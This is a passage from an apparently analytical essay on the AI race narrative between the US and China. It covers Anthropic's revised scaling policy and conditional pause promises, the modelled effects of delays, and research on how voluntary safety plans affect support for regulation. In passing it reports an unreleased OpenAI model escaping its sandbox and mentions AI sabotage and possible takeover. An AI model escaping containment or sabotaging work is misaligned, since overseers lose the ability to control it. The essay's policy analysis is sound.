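Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, explained the recommendation in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that AGI seemed to be where "everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. The first claim is a belief about what others will do, and the second is about the value of getting there first. Better evidence about China might have changed the Commission's advice if the first claim persuaded it, but it would probably have recommended a race anyway if the second did.

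*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, traces the proposal to years of discussion in Silicon Valley and says it "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, names the essay as one of the two documents that did most to spread the case for a race in 2024. The other was *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI.

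But much of this argument was already familiar in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans. Transformer reports that the commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and had a lasting influence. A congressional body set up to monitor China didn't need Aschenbrenner to make it worry about Chinese technology. He may have had more influence on its choice of AGI as the target and its comparison to the Manhattan Project, but the evidence is mostly timing and resemblance.

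The Commission's critics focused on its evidence. The journalist Garrison Lovely called it "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete on the day of the report. Mateusz notes that the Commission cited nothing to show that China's government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage, and warns that following the Commission's advice could trigger the race it claimed to be responding to.

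### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner and the Commission were describing a real contest if China was already racing for superintelligence. Otherwise, their account was closer to the false belief in Merton's original definition.

Chinese companies are competing hard. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing reasoning model, R1, four months later. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) also cites Anthropic's evidence that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had copied the abilities of its models. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the models, and could then train their own systems on the answers.

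American officials describe AI development as a national contest. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan declared a race for global dominance, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". These statements are good evidence of what the American government believes, but much weaker evidence of China's intentions.

Kyle Chan, an expert witness, gave Congress a different account of Beijing's aims in April 2026. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan, 2026), he testified that Chinese policymakers weren't trying to achieve AGI. They wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, healthcare and education, and were building up everything from chips to applications for that purpose. The hearing's title suggests that the committee wasn't looking for testimony that played down the competition.

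Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is publicly acting as though it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They point out that America hasn't consistently acted as though it's in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and their evidence can't rule out a secret programme, which would be hard to see from outside.

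The two sides are partly talking about different things. Chinese companies can race to match American products while their government treats AI as an industrial tool. Even a government with no interest in superintelligence might refuse to slow down if it thought doing so would mean losing factories and exports. The claim that China's leaders are making an all-out effort to build superintelligence first matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument, but it has the least public evidence behind it.

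America's actions could change that. Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", their word for a self-fulfilling belief. They fear the same spiral as in Merton's example of two nations, with investment in AI in place of weapons and armies. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the claim that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

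Some effects of American speed on China don't depend on belief in a race. Arbel and Tokson note that the release of o1 showed competitors that its approach worked, so they knew where to direct their research. The faster America discovers what works, the sooner China can copy it. DeepSeek could have followed OpenAI this way even if nobody in either country had ever mentioned a race.

Other analysts think the competitive pressures are too strong for a change of attitude to remove. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, starts by modelling the two countries as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding the prospect of AI "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. If that model is right, American writers didn't cause the rivalry and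 couldn't end it by writing more gently.

Since 2024, the idea of a race has spread through Washington much as Aschenbrenner's critics feared, though he was far from its only source. But more than two years after his essay, and over a year after the White House made winning the race official policy, there is still no public sign of the Chinese crash programme that Hanania worried about. China may be slow to react, or it may be hiding a programme well. It may also be harder to provoke than the critics thought, in which case American talk of a race has done less to draw China into one than they feared.

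China matters less to the minimal safety plans than this argument might suggest. Hobbhahn expects the leading project to be American, and its closest rivals may well be American too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep one another racing even if China dropped out.

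## Company promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic has written its expectations of OpenAI, Google and other competitors into its safety rules. Comparing versions of those rules shows how a company's promises can change once it plans for a race.

In its responsible scaling policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for what its models could do. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with narrower promises, some of which depend on how its competitors behave.

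### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. But the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave much the same reason when he spoke of competitors "blazing ahead".

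Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

The change was less abrupt than it sounds, because the 2024 policy already contained an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic had also loosened other details before, but mostly for technical reasons, listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In 2024 it doubled the interval between routine tests to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that its models weren't yet dangerous enough to justify the requirement.

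Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do, whatever its rivals do | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves of a model become much more able to cause a catastrophe |
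| Help expert teams develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and share policy proposals with governments | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to a demanding standard set by the research organisation RAND |
| Sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
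| Do the work of top research teams | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment and publish the findings, with outside review | Make a strong case that hostile states, malicious employees and the AIs themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. For AI that can automate research, it writes that it can't guarantee safety by acting alone. The gap between what it recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is therefore widest for the most powerful systems, where a promise to pause would matter most.

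### The terms for rivals

In Appendix A, Anthropic commits to doing more in three cases that depend on its competitors' situation or conduct. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which in February 2026 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
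- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

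Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. The table below compares three kinds of promise, assuming a close race and safeguards that aren't ready.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Pause whatever they do | Pause unless one is clearly reckless | Delay only if all are clearly careful |
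|---|---|---|---|
| All are clearly careful | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| It can't tell | Pause | Pause | No promise |
| At least one is clearly reckless | Pause | No promise | No promise |

The first promise is roughly the one from 2023, and the last is the one from 2026. The 2024 exception came close to the middle promise. Anthropic's argument about the least careful developers setting the pace applies to the bottom row, so it would justify the middle promise. To justify the last one, Anthropic also has to treat rivals it knows little about as if they were reckless. It could reply that by the time it had proof of recklessness, it might already have fallen too far behind to respond.

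For a competitor, Appendix A is both a warning that Anthropic may not stop and an offer to slow down on stated terms. The payoffs from the earlier assurance game help show when the offer would work. Each company gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a company that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose Anthropic holds back only when it can see that its rival is doing so, and that it recognises genuine restraint with probability *d*. A rival can then expect 4*d* from holding back and 2 from racing, so holding back is better if *d* is more than one half.

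This is also true in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as Anthropic never mistakes racing for restraint. Anthropic won't hold back for a rival that races, so the rival can't collect the extra reward for racing against a restrained opponent. An unconditional promise to pause would let that rival win. In the assurance game, though, an unconditional promise would persuade the rival to hold back if the rival believed it, and Anthropic wouldn't have to check anything.

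Having several competitors makes Anthropic's condition harder to meet. If four rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four. Two companies with the same condition could also each wait for the other to go first.

Anthropic would be the judge of that evidence, too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's later call for a slowdown, asking whether an industry should police itself when the company making the proposal is winning the race. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in version 3.0 that having outside bodies oversee every relevant developer would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations.

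Anthropic also made it harder for itself to use other companies' recklessness as an excuse. If it judges the industry's risk to be high but wants to go ahead partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and explain how that analysis affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the danger from rivals plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with power over the board.

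### What later versions changed

Version 3.1 followed in April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording. Anthropic (2026) said in its notes on the update that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. By version 3.4, in July, the company had written in Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific promises didn't cover.

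Anthropic called this a clarification and not a significant change. It gives a competitor some reason to think that Anthropic might pause even if its rivals don't, but Anthropic has only reserved the right to pause and hasn't promised to do so.

The July version also defines more exactly the "highly capable" models that trigger the promises to delay. A model now counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. If human-led progress slowed by half while AI assistance doubled what remained, overall progress would be steady and Anthropic wouldn't treat the threshold as crossed, however much it depended on AI. A competitor would therefore be wrong to expect Anthropic to slow down as soon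 as AI does a large share of its research.

### The argument over the change

Defenders of the rewrite can start with the safeguards that Karnofsky and GovAI's analysts have pointed to. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving them. The company also considers the pressure that the old policy put on staff a success, and hopes to maintain it by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress. Defenders can argue that Anthropic has given up a promise about an extreme case while keeping most of what the policy did in practice.

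The new version is also more honest. A company misleads everyone if it keeps a promise in place that it expects to break when a competitor gets ahead. Legislators who believed the old promise might have thought Anthropic could keep its most powerful models safe by itself, but the company now says it can't.

RogerDearnaley used rough numbers to defend the underlying strategy in the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If there is an 80% chance that things go well when a company develops very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for that company, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible.

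Whether a company should stop racing depends on what its rivals would do next. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning the race. If it keeps racing, the overall chance of success is about 67%. If it stops and nobody follows, the chance is 60%. If it stops and everyone follows, suppose the extra time raises the chance to 95%. Stopping is better if there is more than a 19% chance that everyone would follow. A company that assumes nobody would follow sets that chance at zero, so it will never find a reason to stop on its own.

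Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. Another commenter on the same post guessed that Amodei puts the chance of disaster very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. If the heads of three companies all believe this about themselves, all three will calculate that they should keep going.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy encourages this kind of race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and makes rivals want to copy them. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

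This is an attempt to make a good expectation self-fulfilling. A rival that thinks talented people will avoid careless companies has a reason to be careful, and careful companies then become normal. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race for superintelligence draws others into both races at once. He doesn't think better safety practices make up for the extra speed, because he considers the standard of safety at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works from second place.

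Withdrawing the 2023 promise also hurts the strategy by giving rivals a reason to distrust the terms in Appendix A. They have just seen Anthropic replace an earlier commitment when it looked too burdensome, and may reasonably expect it to revise these terms too. Anthropic records every revision in public, so rivals would be able to see any change.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

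Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that description, Anthropic didn't have the clear lead that would have triggered its first promise to delay. He also didn't justify the decision by pointing to careful competitors. The company therefore seems to have used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April.

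This counts against the view that a company that plans for a race will never slow down by itself. But the concession is small by the planners' standards. The imaginary leaders in Hobbhahn's plan are willing to wait three months, and in Greenblatt's Plan C the leading company spends at least two months of its lead on safety.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety-related work. It would extend the delay if the work wasn't good enough by January. The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This came less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when investors might have preferred to hear about faster development.

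One LessWrong commenter asked how anyone could tell the delay from safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that after such a public statement, somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third thought that faking a pause now would sacrifice the company's reputation for very little gain, but could imagine it happening in the last few months before superintelligence. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could settle questions like this. Anthropic has started working with some, though the LessWrong discussion doesn't use any of their findings.

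### How much time it buys

AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland and his colleagues think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Staff can still run experiments and improve their methods with existing models, and the next model can benefit from what they learn.

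Amodei announced a second measure that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, at least initially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives, while Lifland and his colleagues looked at two earlier milestones.

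| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland and colleagues |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland and colleagues |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland and colleagues |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
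| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland and colleagues |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland and colleagues |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland and his colleagues assume that the waits apply throughout the period in which AI automates its own development. The effects build up because a wait can be repeated with each new model. They stay modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

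Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't provide that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and he had compared Amodei's September essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

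The estimates measure only how long the dangerous capabilities take to arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the risk could fall by a worthwhile amount even if those capabilities arrive only two days later. A longer delay could achieve very little if the staff had no good use for it. The critics' objection is strongest if alignment needs years of work, as Lifland and his colleagues believe, because even very efficient staff couldn't finish that work in six weeks.

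### What the rivals did

OpenAI had slowed down first. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said it had paused in September, also after a sandbox escape. These may be two pauses or two accounts of the same one.

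In September the companies began responding to each other more openly. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other companies. At about the same time, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which included a commitment to let in outside evaluators. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

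Altman's reply is the best evidence here that one company's restraint can encourage another's. But it concerned a measure that required fairly little sacrifice, and Altman had been considering a slowdown before the essay came out.

It's harder to see a response to the November delay. Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argued that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a way to measure such limits the week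 before, so OpenAI was probably preparing the essay before Amodei's announcement.

Both companies now say they would accept limits that bind everyone. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both acknowledge slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Like the two chief executives' answers at Davos, these statements are consistent with an assurance game but don't prove that the companies are in one. Competition law may stop them from agreeing on a pace, and Amodei has asked for an American antitrust waiver so that they can coordinate. Until they get one, published terms like those in Appendix A are one of the few ways for a company to tell its rivals what it would do if they slowed down.

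### Where the ideas came from

Some outside influence on Anthropic's decisions is documented. Readers' comments led the company to clarify that it was free to pause, and it later used that freedom. Its recommendations for the industry refer to RAND's security levels, and Amodei took the word "pacing" from the employees' statement.

The stated reasons for the two main decisions don't include any outside safety plan. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by the expected behaviour of other developers, and in the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei mentioned only the need for better alignment and security. Version 3.0 shares its central assumption with the plans by Hobbhahn, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, but people at Anthropic compete with OpenAI and Google and had plenty of other reasons to expect a race.

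The waiting period has a closer match in outside work. Lifland points out that he and his colleagues at AI Futures Project had already written about the idea, partly under the name "deployment lags". Anthropic may have got it from them, from its own staff, or from conversations between the two groups. If it came from AI Futures Project, then an outside plan for slowing the race down influenced Anthropic.

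## Whether assuming no regulation weakens the case for it

Anthropic's promises to slow down depend on its rivals because no law holds all the companies to the same pace. Such a law could solve that problem, so a safety plan that made one less likely could do harm even if every company followed the plan carefully. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan is an obvious candidate, since he assumes there won't be any major AI legislation in the United States or Britain.

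A plan that assumes no regulation could weaken the case for it in three ways. Readers might decide that regulation is unnecessary because companies can handle the problem without it. They might decide that it is hopeless because even the experts seem to have given up on it. Or the plan might change nobody's opinion of regulation but take up time that people would otherwise have spent campaigning for it.

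| Effect of the plan | Whose behaviour has to change | What critics would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Law looks unnecessary | Legislators, officials and voters | They accept weaker rules because they have heard of a technical alternative |
| Law looks hopeless | Campaigners, company staff and sympathetic officials | They stop asking for rules that they still want |
| Less time goes into winning law | Researchers and their funders | They would otherwise have worked on regulation |

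An author who tries to counter one of these effects can make another worse. A frank warning that the plan leaves a large risk of disaster should make law look more necessary, but it may make the situation look more hopeless. It also doesn't recover the time people spent on the plan.

Social scientists have a good deal of evidence, mostly from climate policy, about whether a weak measure makes a strong one look unnecessary. They call this effect crowding out. The best source on lost time is an argument between Hobbhahn and one of his readers.

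### The work that Hobbhahn left out

Akash's comment on Hobbhahn's post began by giving the plan a longer name. He would call it a short-timeline plan that assumes governments stay out and technical tools do most of the work. He then imagined its opposite, a plan that assumes technical tools won't be enough and relies on the American government to oversee AI development, restrain the race and greatly improve security. That plan would include:

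- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities;
- explanations of the risks for senior policymakers, from carefully chosen people who have practised answering objections;
- advice for companies that have fallen far behind the leader, which might merge with it and help, or join in a costly push to make governments take the danger seriously;
- emergency preparations, so that governments notice urgent risks and respond in time;
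- proposals for a government that suddenly becomes much more worried, including designs for a large public AI project and ways to verify that everyone is obeying the rules.

Some of this would increase government involvement without adding restraint. Akash mentioned the Manhattan Project as one model for a public project, and the U.S.-China Commission had also used it as its model for winning the race.

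Akash expected people to reply that the government was very unlikely to act in time, but he thought nobody could be confident of that. A new administration was about to take over, under a president who was harder to predict than most. Nobody knew whether AI would cause serious incidents or how persuasive the demonstrations would be. Many people had also failed to foresee how much ChatGPT would increase Washington's interest in AI.

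Hobbhahn didn't defend the omission, and said he would love to see Akash's idea in more detail. Writing his own plan had helped him set priorities, and he thought a similar piece that relied mainly on governance might do the same for policy work. Dividing the work this way is reasonable as long as somebody writes the governance plan. *AI 2040*, which Hobbhahn supported, is roughly a plan of that kind, but it came out 18 months later.

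Hobbhahn's plan overlaps slightly with Akash's list. *What's the short timeline plan?* recommends that researchers prepare demonstrations for policymakers, because a good one can make a distant, theoretical problem feel real and urgent. Hobbhahn also wants companies to publish detailed plans so that governments can criticise them. He wants governments to be much better informed even though he assumes they will do little.

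The post took time away from the campaign for regulation only if people would otherwise have spent that time on the campaign. If Hobbhahn hadn't written about monitoring AI models, he would probably have done some other technical work. Critics have a better case about readers who are still choosing a career and funders with a fixed budget. Hobbhahn suggested that a funder offer a prize for the best short-timeline plan, with experts as judges. If the rules required entrants to assume that governments would do nothing, the prize could divert far more effort than his post did.

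One commenter in the discussion said he would abandon all but the most minimal governance work in a world where better algorithms soon let almost anyone train a superintelligence, because he thought regulation would be more or less useless there. Another commenter was about 80% confident that this was the real world, and didn't want to give up in 80% of cases. The first commenter's view follows from a belief about how AI will develop, so he might have reached it without reading a plan that left governments out.

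Another commenter thought that even the technical plan needed more help from governments. Under Hobbhahn's minimum standard of security, the most capable state spies could still steal a model if they made it a top priority. The commenter thought companies almost certainly couldn't reach the next level of security alone within two or three years. They suggested heavy government investment, or persuading rival states to join an international project, though they suspected the second would break one of Hobbhahn's assumptions.

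### Voluntary rules and painless policies

Companies sometimes regulate themselves in the hope that governments won't do it for them. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether this works by measuring how voters, activists and government officials responded in experiments when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect on activists, whom the researchers reached with help from the conservation organisation Audubon, is striking.

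The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which is awkward for AI safety planners because they often want full participation. Hobbhahn would like all the leading companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and quintuples the cost of high-stakes ones. Such an agreement could make AI safer, but it could also persuade legislators that the industry had the problem under control.

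But Malhotra and colleagues measured people's reactions to a programme, and a voluntary rule can have a different effect over several years. AI companies' voluntary frameworks became the model for laws in California and New York. Legislators may feel less need for a law when companies first adopt a rule, but later find one easier to pass because the companies already do most of what it requires.

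Another set of experiments, by the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, looked at policies that cost people almost nothing. Mother Jones' *Support for climate change policies is a mile wide* (2019) discusses this work. The researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants were also offered a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forcing or charging them. This one would give households a renewable-energy plan by default. Participants offered the nudge could choose both policies.

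| Participants | Support for the tax when it was the only option or came first | Support when the nudge was also an option or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | 70% | 55% |
| 401 in a repeat of that experiment | 72% | 63% |
| 399 who read that the tax would be painful | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 others who read the same | 45% | 26% |
| 409 who considered the policies one after the other | 61% | 43% |
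| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 in the last experiment | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Three of the differences fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but seven drops in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. More than half of the policy school's graduates had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, and the effect appeared among those graduates too.

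The researchers also checked whether people dislike choosing two policies at once. Offering a nudge about retirement savings didn't change support for the carbon tax. But support for a larger social security tax fell from 59% to 41% when people considered the savings nudge first. So a painless policy seems to reduce support for a painful one only if both address the same problem.

On average, people thought the nudge would cut pollution at least as much as the tax, although the tax would cut far more. In the last experiment, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve, and 72% of that group supported the tax. They told another group that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% of that group supported the tax. Either piece of information undid the crowding out, and neither made the nudge less popular.

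But ignorance doesn't fully explain the effect. Mother Jones quotes the researchers' finding that the nudge put people off the tax even when they knew the tax was more effective. Hagmann and his colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people who would rather not pay exaggerate what the cheap option can do. An official who doesn't want a fight with the AI industry has a similar motive to exaggerate what monitoring can do.

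### When the alternative is frightening

Climate scientists have worried for years that people will lose interest in cutting emissions if they hear about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The worry about safety plans is similar, because in both cases talking about a fallback might weaken the effort to avoid needing it.

Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this on 658 people in Germany. Each participant had €10 and could spend any of it on carbon offsets, at €1 for 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. People who had read only basic information about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average. Those who had also read about particle spraying, including its risks, bought 4.6. A third group, which read extra material about climate change to make its text about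 as long as the second group's, bought 4.2.

These differences could easily be due to chance. But after adjusting for age, education, attitudes and a few other things, Merk et al. estimate that reading about particle spraying added a statistically significant 0.77 offsets. They left out nearly half of the people who finished the experiment, mostly for going through it too quickly to have read carefully.

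Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among people who had first read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who hadn't. Again, the raw difference isn't significant, but it is significant after an adjustment that raises it to 3.5 points. The adjustment controls for how effective people thought the tax would be, but they gave that opinion only after the reading. If the reading also changed that opinion, the adjusted figure is hard to interpret.

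Almost all of the increase came from people who already liked the tax. Support rose from 80% to 86% among people with egalitarian views and stayed at about 46% among those who favoured hierarchy. If people react to AI in the same way, a frightening plan might rally supporters of regulation without winning over its opponents.

Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024) reports a much larger test, which showed climate messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook. Mentioning geoengineering had little effect on their willingness to support an American environmental charity, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme. In a laboratory game, however, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) found that players generally cooperated more on cutting emissions when geoengineering was possible.

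Together, these studies are good evidence that hearing about geoengineering doesn't usually reduce people's support for cutting emissions. The evidence that it increases their support is weaker.

### Which of these a safety plan resembles

None of these studies compared the renewable-energy nudge directly with geoengineering, so any explanation of the different results is partly a guess. The type of sacrifice can't fully explain the difference, because Hagmann's team and Cherry's team both asked about a carbon tax.

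Fear probably explains some of it. Of the Germans who read about particle spraying, 42% said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said less. Merk et al. think people bought more offsets because they wanted to make the spraying less likely. A renewable-energy plan is pleasant to think about, so it wouldn't give people that motive. Alarm about climate change doesn't seem to have caused the extra purchases, since people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more.

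People could also choose the nudge immediately, which may have let them feel they had dealt with the problem, whereas the Germans and the American voters could only read about geoengineering. People's expectations of the alternative seem to matter too. Cherry and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raimi and others in which geoengineering crowded out emission cuts when the researchers presented it as a major solution. But the German participants who thought particle spraying would be effective didn't buy fewer offsets, so believing in the alternative doesn't always make people do less about emissions.

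A safety plan for a race could weaken or strengthen support for regulation, depending on how people summarise it. "Companies will monitor their models, test them and restrict what they can do" sounds like the nudge, because these measures are cheap and reassuring and companies can start them today. "Companies will use AIs they don't trust to make the next AIs safe, and takeover may be the most likely result" sounds more like geoengineering. Both summaries fairly describe plans such as Greenblatt and Larsen's.

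In the original plans, Hobbhahn says his suggestions aren't anywhere near sufficient, and Greenblatt and Larsen are very open about the danger. These warnings work much like telling people how little the nudge would achieve. But a legislator who hears about the same measures from a company lobbyist may never hear the warnings, so the companies' summaries are more likely than the plans themselves to crowd out support for regulation.

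Planners could also change the order of their proposals. In the experiment with 409 people, more supported the tax if they considered it before the nudge, and support for the nudge was about the same either way. If this carries over to AI, a planner could begin with the laws that would help most, then explain what to do without them, and lose no support for the technical measures.

None of these experiments was about AI, and most of the participants had no power to make law. Merk et al. warn that policymakers and interest groups might react differently from their participants. The results for officials and policy graduates suggest that experience in government doesn't protect people from crowding out, at least when the alternative is mild. The experiment on officials by Malhotra and colleagues was the pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel. Researchers could fairly easily show its members a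 voluntary AI safety plan and ask whether they still want a law.

### How officials and companies argue against AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States mostly talk about China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects many examples and uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea behind them, that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

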